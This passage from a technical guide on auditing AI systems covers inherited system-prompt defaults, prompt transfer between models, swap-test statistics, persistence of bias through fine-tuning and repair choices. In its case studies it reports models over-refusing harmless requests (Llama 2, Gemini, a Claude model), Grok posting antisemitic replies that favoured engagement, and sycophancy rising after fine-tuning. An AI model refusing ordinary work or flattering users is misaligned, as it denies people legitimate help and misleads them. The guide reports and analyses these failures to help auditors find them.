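These layers can conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes transcripts of the company's staff using Claude Code, its coding agent. Single requests contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so.

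The order of the text can also change without anyone editing it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, one of the company's main programming interfaces places top-level instructions after the rest of the input for models from GPT-6.2 onward. A template can also put text in the wrong place. Hugging Face user ricklamers pointed out in *Update for correct tool use system prompt* that a template for Llama 3.1 placed the list of tools in a user message instead of the system prompt.

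### Qwen's name in other developers' models

The chat template for Qwen2.5 contains a default system prompt that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that many models have such a line so that they can answer questions like "Who are you?" The template inserts the prompt only if the conversation has no system message, so a developer who doesn't write one gets the default without asking for it.

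The line still appears in derived models. *The template of this model*, a note on Hugging Face, shows the same sentence in a default prompt that also tells the model to think step by step. Somebody apparently added the new instruction without removing the old identity.

Deleting the line may not be enough, because a model can also learn its maker's name in training. Qwen3 has no default system prompt but still names its creator correctly. It is a different generation from Qwen2.5, though, so this doesn't show how much Qwen2.5 depends on the line. An auditor can test a derived model by asking who made it under three conditions: with the line, without it, and with another company's name substituted in the line. If the model still names Alibaba without the line, training contributes to the answer. If it gives the substituted name, a better prompt can hide the inherited answer but hasn't removed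 it from the model.

### Llama 2's safety prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default prompt that told the model to be helpful "while being safe" and listed seven kinds of content to avoid. Users soon complained that the model refused harmless requests. Meta then recommended removing the prompt as the default, saying that overly broad instructions to be cautious, among other things, can cause such refusals. It kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment.

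Training was very probably also a cause. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reproduces a figure from Meta's own paper in which refusals of borderline requests rose steeply with safety training. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, called Meta's claimed false refusal rate of 0.05 percent clearly wrong. Meta's notice did not compare refusal rates with and without the prompt, so nobody outside the company can tell from the notice alone how much the prompt and the training each contributed.

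Suppose a model refuses 12 of 100 harmless questions with the old prompt and 5 without it. The prompt accounts for 7 of the refusals, and training or some other layer of text accounts for the other 5. This result applies only to this combination of prompt and model. A model with less safety training might refuse only one more question with the prompt than without it.

Meta also couldn't correct every copy of Llama 2. At least one converted version on Hugging Face still lists the full safety prompt in the model's template, so anyone who uses that template restores the default that Meta withdrew.

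### Grok's deprecated instructions

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed an update made late on July 7 to code upstream of the bot, which added deprecated instructions to the model's input. The update was active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI then removed the old code and restructured the system.

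xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the result. xAI held three instructions responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a customer service product, the last two would look harmless. In a thread full of hate speech, by xAI's account, they led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce what users had already written.

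This is better evidence than Meta offered, because xAI ran an experiment, but it published neither the test questions nor the result of each removal. xAI also stated that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If so, the added lines were necessary for what happened. But they may not have been sufficient, since they might only have made a differently trained model rude. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, considers Grok's training a likely factor. Elon Musk's comment that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts" is consistent with either the added lines or the training as a cause.

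Czopek also reports that xAI had made an earlier change to Grok's published prompt, over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI's explanation covers only the later update, so outsiders can't tell whether the two changes strengthened each other. Someone with access could test Grok with each change alone, with both and with neither, and then repeat the four tests with another model.

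The case also shows why an auditor should read the text that reaches the model, not just the file where the team keeps its prompt. The deprecated lines entered through code, so a careful review of the published prompt wouldn't have found them.

### Gemini's historical images

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, after it produced inaccurate and offensive pictures. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known failures of earlier image generators and to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce images of only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those specifying a historical context. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended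 and refused some ordinary requests.

Raghavan never said what he meant by "tuning". It could have been a standing instruction, further training, a program that rewrote users' requests, or some combination, so we can't tell from his account how much was due to the prompt and how much to training. The episode shows how a correction for one set of cases can cause errors in another, though it isn't a clear example of an inherited default, because Google's team made these choices for the new feature. An auditor who finds an instruction to vary the people in pictures should test it on requests for pictures of a particular person, period or place.

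### Instructions that newer models no longer need

Model makers now publish guides for moving a prompt from an older model to a newer one. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives an example of an instruction that has become harmful. Developers had written lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because earlier models didn't use their tools often enough. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so these lines may make them use the tool when they don't need it. Anthropic recommends plain wording, such as "Use this tool when..."

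Other instructions have had the same fate. The reasons in the second column are partly inferred from the makers' advice.

| Old instruction | Probable original reason | Possible effect on a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | Long-winded answers | GPT-5.6 leaves out too much |
| Ask before acting, stated several times | Changes that nobody had approved | GPT-5.6 asks for approval of safe, expected actions |
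| Verify your work before finishing | Careless errors | Claude Opus 5 checks too much, which costs time and tokens |
| Avoid lists and bold text | Too much formatting | Claude Fable 5.1 leaves out structure that the content needs |
| Explain your reasoning in the answer | A wish to see how the model reached its answer | Claude Fable 5 may refuse the request |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the next two from Anthropic's general guide, and the last from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. The last fault could be especially confusing to trace, because if the product sends refused requests to a fallback model, users get answers from an older model and the team may conclude that the new one is disappointing. On emphatic wording more generally, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to reserve words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions,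 and to describe how to decide in other cases.

A small test in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building Llama applications, measured excessive tool use. The toolkit's developers had found that its default prompt for Llama 3.2 worked poorly when a question didn't require a tool. The developer ehhuang (2025) then compared that prompt with a new version, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 20 questions that require facts from several sources. With the old prompt, the model made 70 tool calls and reached the limit of five calls on 11 questions. With the new one, it made 39 calls and reached the limit on 3. Correct answers rose only from four to five, which could easily be chance, but the drop in tool calls is less likely to be. A much smaller model did equally badly with either prompt.

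Anthropic removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and found no measurable loss in its coding tests. Some of the deleted rules were crude. One was to write no comments in code by default, because older models' comments were often wrong, but complicated code sometimes needs comments. The new prompt has an instruction to write code that matches the surrounding code. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66 percent.

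Both companies tested their own models on their own coding tasks. Anthropic originally wrote some of its strict guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and an ordinary coding test might never show that such a safeguard was useful.

Newer models don't always need shorter prompts. *Prompt Migration*, a 2025 paper about moving an application called Tursio to GPT-4.1, describes prompts that grew from a few lines to a page because the new model needed more structure. It reports that results improved significantly after the rewrite. The safest reading is that a prompt has to fit a particular model, and that a guide for one model is poor evidence of what the next one needs.

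### Moving a prompt to another model

In controlled studies of how well prompts transfer between models, researchers typically try many versions of a prompt on one model, then give the best version to other models unchanged.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts optimized for one model on other models, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. The borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percent compared with each model's baseline, but almost one answer in ten differed from the baseline answer. A team that looked only at the overall score would think very little had changed.

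Transferred prompts did better on chess puzzles. Of 49 transfers in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 raised average accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more accurate with one transferred prompt than with any prompt optimized for it directly.

Prompts transferred best between models in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which searched for sets of ten system prompts that would make a model's creative writing more varied. On three other models, prompts found with a small Qwen model produced 84 to 112 percent of the gains in diversity and novelty that came from prompts made for those models, and were never significantly worse in quality. The experiment used only one dataset and one search for each source model.

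The purpose of the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Guidance on how to write in varied ways can help almost any model, whereas a prompt that corrects one model's typical mistakes does little for a model that makes different ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* explains its own result this way. The distinction is useful in an audit because instructions about the product are more likely to remain useful after a change of model than instructions about the old model's faults.

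A prompt optimized for one model may help another model less, or even make its results worse. *APO-DD* (2026) optimized prompts for sorting a busy group chat into separate conversations, using Qwen3.5-9B, then moved them to Gemma-4-12B. On Gemma, one version usually still beat the simple starting prompt, but another, which had consistently helped Qwen, did worse than the starting prompt in most configurations. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but generally by less, and in a few cases they made results worse. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites work by Voronov and colleagues (2024) in which the best prompt templates failed to transfer even within a family of models.

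Agents can carry saved state as well as a prompt from one model to the next. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) loaded the same saved agent state into three models and measured how often each complied after being pressured. Reloading the state into the same model made no significant difference. Moving it between GLM and Gemma shifted compliance by 3.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2), and moving it between Gemma and DeepSeek shifted compliance by 2.5 points. Moving it between GLM and DeepSeek made no significant difference. These shifts are small, but 3 points may be too much for a rule that protects customers' money.

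### Running the check

The auditor first captures the full text that the model receives. If the team runs the model itself, she prints the output of the chat template just before the tokenizer processes it. With a hosted model, she saves the complete request and marks anything the provider may add as unknown. If the provider reports input token counts, she can send a one-word message, and a count in the hundreds suggests there is text she hasn't seen. She should repeat the capture with and without a system message and with tools on and off, since a template may insert different text in each case.

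She then splits the text into separate instructions and records when each one was added, who added it, which model the product used then, and what fault that person wanted to fix. The version history often contains these details. An odd prohibition, such as the line against creature words in the prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, was usually added after a particular incident. Lines that contain expired offers, former product names or references to tools that no longer exist need no experiment.

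For the rest, she needs a fixed test set with ordinary tasks, examples of each fault that an instruction was meant to prevent, and cases where the instruction shouldn't apply. The examples of old faults are essential because ordinary tasks can miss rare errors. If a model without a certain line makes a serious error once in 1,000 tasks, there is an 82 percent chance that 200 ordinary tasks will show no such error, and the line will look useless.

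OpenAI recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. An auditor can begin with groups and then test single instructions within any group that matters. Because answers vary from run to run, she runs the unchanged prompt twice to see how many results differ by chance. She then counts the tasks that succeed only without the instruction (*b*) and those that succeed only with it (*c*):

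z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If removing a line fixes 18 answers and breaks 6, z is 12 / √24, or about 2.4. A value above 2 or below −2 would occur by chance about once in 20 tests. With 40 useless instructions, she should expect about two such results, so she repeats the test for any line that seems to matter. Removing lines one at a time can also mislead her if two lines duplicate each other, because deleting either one has no effect. She therefore also needs to compare the final shortened prompt with the original.

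The model can help find instructions that may be causing problems. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends auditing skills and project files, because GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions in them. It suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the line that made it pause or change direction. A model's explanation of its own behavior can be wrong, but it can be tested by removing the quoted line and checking whether the behavior changes.

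The table shows results for an invented shop assistant that has moved to a newer model. The test set has 200 conversations and runs in a copy of the system that can't touch real orders.

| Instruction | Date and original reason | Result without it | Decision | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST look up the order" | March 2025; old model guessed delivery dates | Needless lookups fall from 58 to 7; no guessed dates | Replace with "Look up the order when the customer asks about one" | Next model change |
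| "Be concise" | June 2025; long-winded answers | 18 answers improve, 6 get worse | Remove | Next model change |
| "Reread your answer twice" | Unknown | Same score, 20% fewer tokens | Remove | Next model change |
| "The summer sale ends August 31" | July 2025; customers asked about the sale | Not tested | Delete | None |
| "Never approve a refund over $100" | January 2025; company policy | Three large refunds approved | Keep, and block such refunds in software | Yearly |

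The new wording in the first row has to pass the same tests before it goes into the product. An instruction's age is a poor reason to delete it. The refund rule, for example, came from company policy, not from a fault in the old model.

A review date can be a calendar date or an event, such as a change of model. Temporary facts need one most. Willison reproduces part of the default prompt for Claude Opus 5, including a notice that access to two other Claude models was suspended in June 2026. The notice includes the dates of the suspension and a warning that the situation may have changed since. A later model may learn about the suspension in training and no longer need the notice, but the notice will stay in the prompt until somebody removes it.

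The team should archive deleted instructions together with their tests, because the faults they corrected can return in a later model. In its guide for GPT-5.1, OpenAI suggested emphasizing persistence in the prompt. It later described GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent, and advised developers to define when it should stop. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, OpenAI again recommends telling the model to keep working until the task is complete.

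## Testing the assembled system and choosing a repair

An auditor who has checked every component separately still has to test them together, because components that each work as their makers intended can cause a fault in combination.

### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

Neumann and Singh call it a "cascade" when components' effects build on each other as information moves through a system. Their example is an imagined chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The company's server receives a crisis plan, a language model writes a reply that follows it, and the system files a formal report, so ordinary stress ends up being handled as a high-priority case.

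Each step is reasonable on its own. An auditor who tested the classifier only on single messages would not see how it responds to the added history. If she tested only the finished chatbot, she might notice the needless report but not know which connection caused it. She should test each component on the real output of the components before it, as well as on its own test set.

Neumann and Singh report no experiments, but *MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports measurements from a detector of faked medical images that keeps revising itself while in use. In one round, the system accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. The detector then recognized 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes. It had previously been better at recognizing fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not restore that balance.

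Improving one component can also make the whole system worse, as in a correction cascade. Retraining the downstream models often fixes this, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that performance can stay worse even after retraining, including in a realistic system that uses stereo images to detect cars and pedestrians. This could happen if a new depth estimator gets better at roads and walls, which fill most of the picture, but worse at pedestrians. Its average score would rise, but the detector would lose information that retraining can't recover.

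### How an upstream choice limits later ones

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a downstream team can undo an upstream supplier's choice. They used Waterbirds, a collection of photographs showing land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The model has to identify the type of bird, and it counts as fair here if its answers don't depend on the background.

Both the supplier's base model and the fine-tuned model learned by reducing the same kind of loss:

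loss = classification error + α × unfairness

The number α sets how strongly training penalizes unfairness. The researchers varied it from 0 to 25.6 for the base model and again for fine-tuning. They used three definitions of fairness, which required both backgrounds to have equal rates of positive answers, equal false positive rates, or equal rates of both false and true positives. They trained more than 10,000 models, all with the small image network ResNet18.

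The stronger the supplier's fairness requirement, the more accuracy the downstream team had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The supplier's definition of fairness also affected the available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness more than the downstream team's own definition did. Hopkins and colleagues emphasize that these results are not an argument against fairness requirements, which they used as one example of a design choice.

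Their theory helps to explain the result. It treats fine-tuning as learning new weights **r** for features that the base model already calculates, and it gives limits on the size of those weights:

(εᵥ / εₚ) × C₅ ≤ |**r**| ≤ ηᵥ × C₆

Here εₚ is how much the base model's answers may depend on a protected trait, and εᵥ is the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. The downstream team's own requirement limits dependence on a different trait to ηᵥ. C₅ and C₆ depend on the models and on the types of requirement. If the supplier held dependence on the first trait to 0.01 and the downstream team wants 0.1, the lower limit on the weights is ten times what it would be if the team had kept 0.01. Larger weights are possible only if ηᵥ is larger too, so the team can undo the supplier's choice only by relaxing its own requirement.

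An auditor who measured only fairness, or only accuracy, could miss this tradeoff. She should fine-tune several versions with different penalties and plot accuracy against fairness. The experiment covers one dataset and one small network, so it doesn't show how large the tradeoff would be in a current language model.

### Designing a swap test

A swap test is fair only if everything except the component stays the same: the test items and their correct answers, the prompt, the software versions, the sampling settings and the scoring program. If the comparison involves training, the data, the number of steps and the effort spent tuning settings should match too. Some of these requirements can conflict. The fourteen *TokSuite* models, for example, received equal numbers of tokens and therefore unequal amounts of text.

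A missing control can spoil an otherwise careful test. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audited models that match people with jobs, using a gender bias score for each of 28 professions. Two versions of the smaller E5 model were fine-tuned from the same starting point. One training method lowered the average bias score by 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.19. The other lowered it by 0.01, which could easily be chance. The audit also included fine-tuned versions of the larger E5 model, but not the original large model. The researchers warn that comparisons involving these larger versions mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of size.

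To separate the effect of a new component from the effect of retraining, an auditor needs up to four versions of the system:

| Version | Component | Rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Unchanged |
| B | New | Unchanged |
| C | New | Retrained |
| D | Old | Retrained in the same way |

Comparing B with A shows what users would experience if the team simply replaced the part. Comparing C with D shows which part is better once the rest of the system has adapted to it. Without D, the auditor might credit the new component with an improvement that came from the extra training.

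Versions A and B are enough if B works well and the team plans no retraining. If B does worse, she needs C and D before she rejects the component. Some components always require C and D. A new tokenizer changes what every token number means, so B would produce nonsense, and a new reward model has no effect until someone trains with it.

Training results also vary because the order of the examples and some starting weights are random. She should therefore train C and D at least three times each and compare the difference between them with the spread across runs of each.

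### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy takes prescription refill requests by phone and is considering a new speech encoder. The auditor runs 1,000 recorded requests, each from a different caller, through both versions of the system. The old version gets 870 right and the new one 900.

Because both versions processed the same recordings, she can sort the results into pairs:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
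|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 830 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 60 |

The 890 recordings on which the versions agree don't help to show which is better. The comparison depends on the 70 requests gained and the 40 lost:

gain = (70 − 40) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points

standard error = √[70 + 40 − (70 − 40)² / 1,000] / 1,000 = 1.04 percentage points

The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true gain is probably between 1 and 5 points. McNemar's test checks whether gains and losses could be equally common:

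McNemar statistic = (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.2

This is the square of the *z* value used earlier to test lines in a system prompt. If the two versions were equally good, the statistic would reach 8.2 only about 4 times in 1,000, so the improvement is very likely real. The calculation assumes that the recordings are independent, so ten recordings from each of 100 callers would give her weaker evidence than it indicates. The result also applies only to these two trained versions, and another training run could give a different one.

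Now suppose that 100 of the callers have a speech disorder:

| Callers | Number | Old version right | New version right | Gained | Lost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a speech disorder | 900 | 790 | 830 | 66 | 26 | +4.4 points |
| With a speech disorder | 100 | 80 | 70 | 4 | 14 | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 900 | 70 | 40 | +3 points |

The new encoder is worse for the callers who already had more trouble with the old one. Their McNemar statistic is 5.6, and the 95 percent interval for their loss is about 2 to 18 points. This doesn't show in the average because the other group is nine times as large.

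With only 20 such callers in the test, the same rates would have produced about one gain and three losses, too few to distinguish from chance. The auditor should choose the groups in advance and collect enough recordings from each, even if the test set no longer has the same mix as the pharmacy's customers. She can weight each group by its real share of customers when she calculates the overall average. If she tests many groups, some will seem to differ by chance, so she should confirm a surprising result on new recordings.

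### When two parts must change together

Changing one part at a time can miss an effect that depends on two. Imagine these scores for a system with an encoder and a language model:

| | Old language model | New language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old encoder** | 87 | 88 |
| **New encoder** | 84 | 93 |

Swapping only the encoder lowers the score by 3 points, and swapping only the language model raises it by 1. If these effects were additive, swapping both would lower the score by 2 points, but the score rises by 6. The 8-point difference is the interaction between the two parts.

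An auditor should test all four combinations of two components if one learned from the other's output, if both correct the same fault, or if a supplier recommends using them together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. The seven changes in *MedForge-RSI* would have required 128 versions. Adding the changes one at a time and rerunning the full test after each is usually enough. This takes seven tests and shows which change the problem first appears after.

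In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used the four-way design to find out where a model's biases come from. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three training runs per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. For each bias, they compared answers to a neutral question with answers to the same question plus a possible trigger.

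Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest of these scores is low, and the groups overlapped a great deal. Some biases also varied substantially between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The two base models differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. The researchers found the same pattern in models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

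### Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited bias

If biases often follow the base model, a team needs to know whether further training can remove them. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 seem to conflict, largely because they differed in how much of the model could change and what the new data contained.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a simple linear model in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* to explain why a bias can survive training on new data. Suppose a model has learned the weights 2, 1 and 5 for three features, and the third feature is the presence of a yellow square in the picture. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature. If the new data contains no yellow squares, the third feature is always 0, so training can change the first two weights but leaves the third at 5.

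They then tried this with real networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network, and adapted it to other image collections without the square. Adding the square to test pictures still caused errors, though fewer when they had retrained the whole network than when they had retrained only its last layer. Next they put the square on random pictures in the new data, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer.

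Natural biases also survived fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model to judge age on 4,000 faces of old men, 1,000 of old women, 1,000 of young men and 4,000 of young women. After they retrained its last layer on a balanced set of faces, it was still more likely to call men old. Networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet still reacted to yellow circles resembling tennis balls after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and no tennis balls. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not react to the circles.

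Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found much less influence from the base model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Reducing gender bias in RoBERTa beforehand barely changed the result. However much they reduced it, the finished model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even a version with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

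A statistical analysis linked the bias to the fine-tuning data. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 percent higher, the ratio of correct answers for "she" to those for "he" was 6.5 percent higher. A large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio. But balancing the pronouns in the data barely helped, perhaps because it didn't change how the biographies described people. In a toxic-comment detection task, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned certain social groups. The pretrained model kept almost the same biases (correlation 0.93), while a model without pretraining lost them (0.09). Fine-tuning data could therefore create a bias, but removing the bias from that data didn't remove it from a model that had already learned it during pretraining.

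In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) had more success with image models by adding counterexamples. They first made a base model that was strongly tuned to gender and fine-tuned it to recognize 11 features of faces, with 1,024 pictures for each. For only four of the features did it produce more gender bias than base models less tuned to gender. About 512 pictures were enough to erase the difference between base models for earrings, but bags under the eyes took about 4,096.

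Wang and Russakovsky then changed the mix of pictures. Women were originally 20 percent of the people with bags under their eyes, and one model's false positive rate was 46 points lower for women than for men. Raising women's share to 30 percent narrowed the gap to 27 points, while overall performance, measured by AUROC, stayed at 0.88. Raising it to 40 percent narrowed the gap to 5 points but lowered the AUROC to 0.85. When they reweighted the existing pictures instead of collecting new ones, a 30 percent share narrowed the gap only to 34 points. They retrained every layer, which they suggest explains why their results were more encouraging than those of Salman and colleagues.

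All of these models are small and old by current standards. More recent work on language models tends to find that biases persist, with some important exceptions. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families on sentences where "he" or "she" could refer to people in different occupations. It measured bias in the models' word probabilities and in their answers to prompts. The two measures correlated at 0.94 or more, and no prompt wording consistently reduced bias. However, a high correlation means only that the occupations kept their relative positions, and the amount of bias can still change. The largest Llama model's average bias fell from 22 to 10 percent when it answered a direct question.

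In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed one model, Olmo 3, through its whole training. They asked it to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each, and counted a bias if it gave the same answer more than 65 percent of the time. They then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias "deep" if the model usually still gave the same answer and "shallow" if it didn't.

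| Stage of training | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| First fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later stages | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep biases therefore seem to come from pretraining, while later training added mostly shallow ones. Current commercial models also had biases of both kinds, on 54.5 percent of the questions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 77.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. An auditor who asks each question in only one wording can't tell the two kinds apart. However, a preference for a particular butterfly is harmless, and nobody has yet shown that biases in hiring or medicine divide in the same way.

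Studies of the models' internals support this. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined which internal parts produce stereotyped answers in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. It found that later training left these parts largely in place and changed their strength modestly. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found little change across eight saved versions of Olmo 3.

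Other faults begin in fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer, led models to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. The rate rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after the first stage of fine-tuning, so replacing the base model would be a poor first repair. A bias in an encoder may also matter less once it is part of a larger system. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that different versions of CLIP became alike when developers adapted them to the same language model, and that their original biases were poor predictors of the resulting models' biases.

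These experiments suggest that fine-tuning works best when the whole model can change and the new data contains many examples that contradict the bias. If the new data omits the subject, the bias may remain unchanged. After fine-tuning, the auditor should therefore test for the old bias with cases that could trigger it, even if the new data contained no such cases.

### Choosing a repair

The table lists the main repairs, roughly from least to most work. The times are approximate because they depend on the size of the models.

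| Repair | Typical cost | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Document the limit | Hours | The entire fault, for anyone who doesn't see or follow the warning |
| Adjust the inputs | Hours to days, plus a little work on every use | The fault in any case the adjustment misses |
| Fine-tune the component | Days, plus new data | Biases that the new data doesn't contradict |
| Retrain the neighboring parts | Days to weeks | Anything the component itself loses |
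| Replace the component | Weeks or more, including retraining and new tests | The new component's own defaults |

Documenting a limit counts as a repair only if someone can act on the note. For a product sold only in Italy, it is enough to note that the tokenizer handles Farsi poorly. But noting that a pharmacy's phone system misunderstands people with speech disorders doesn't help those callers unless the system also offers to connect them to a pharmacist.

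Changing a system's inputs, such as by rewriting a prompt, substituting tokens or adjusting a camera setting, is quick and easy to reverse, but it often works less well than changing the model. Vo and colleagues tried both on Olmo 3. A computer-optimized system prompt reduced deep biases from 10.8 to 9.2 percent of questions and shallow ones from 25.0 to 19.2 percent. Fine-tuning on varied answers reduced deep biases to 6.3 percent and shallow ones to 14.7 percent.

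Fine-tuning removed about 42 percent of the deep biases and 41 percent of the shallow ones, while the prompt removed 15 percent of the deep biases and 23 percent of the shallow ones. The researchers conclude that deep biases are harder to remove with either method because they fell by fewer percentage points, but there were fewer deep biases to begin with. The relative reductions are a reason for caution about using prompts to remove deep biases, but they don't show that fine-tuning has the same weakness.

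Retraining the neighboring parts makes sense when the component's output contains what the product needs but those parts don't use it well. Retraining can't help if the information is missing from the output, as with the saturation settings that lowered a detector's accuracy even after retraining. In that case the team has to change the setting, replace the component, or add another source of the information.

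In the pharmacy example, the team could keep the old encoder until it has fine-tuned the new one on recordings from callers with speech disorders. The other callers would then have to wait for an improvement of about 4 points. If the team used the new encoder immediately, the smaller group would lose about 10 points. The team can't choose between these options from the statistics alone, but a repair that makes refills harder for people who may also struggle to explain the mistake needs a strong justification.

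A quick repair can be sensible while the team prepares a better one, but someone then has to remove it. A filter that corrects an encoder's errors may damage the output of a better encoder, just as a model that divides by 1.1 gives wrong results once its input signal is accurate. The provenance record should therefore have a separate entry for every repair, listing the fault it corrects, the test that showed it worked, and the event that should prompt its removal.

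### When to audit again

After any change to a component, auditors should recheck it and everything downstream of it on their diagram. Such changes include a new version of supporting software, a different chat template and the repairs themselves. Earlier results usually remain valid for parts that neither feed into the changed component nor receive its output.

A new use can require an audit even if no file has changed. The team may start selling the product in another country, accept pictures from a different camera, or let the system carry out decisions that a person used to approve. The auditor should then check which statements in the provenance record are no longer true. A limit that was harmless in the old use may cause a failure in the new one, as the limit on horizontal velocity did on Ariane 5.

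Suppliers can also change a hosted model without telling customers. To catch this, the team can keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 test items, including some from each important group, and run it every week. It should compare individual answers as well as the total score, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total. A change larger than the usual variation between two runs is a reason to repeat the full test.

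Agents need more frequent checks because they may choose their tools while they work. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent can assemble a new chain of components for each task, so an audit of one chain may not cover the next. The team can restrict the agent to tools that the auditor has tested and record which ones it uses for each task. The team should run a new check when the agent requests a tool outside the list, when it combines tools in a way that no test has covered, or when a user reports a problem that the existing tests can't reproduce.

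## Tracing an unwanted habit back to its source

Even a careful audit will miss some inherited defaults, and the first sign of one may be an odd habit in a finished product. The auditor then has to work backward from the behavior to the component that caused it. OpenAI did this when its models began to talk about goblins, and described the search in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

### How OpenAI found the source

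In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Since the release, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

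With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". This gives two ratios:

share of mentions / share of responses = 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 27

Nerdy rate / rate in all other responses = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

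The first compares Nerdy with the average for all responses, which Nerdy pushes up. The second is more useful to an auditor because it compares Nerdy with the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy produced about 78 times as many mentions of goblins per response.

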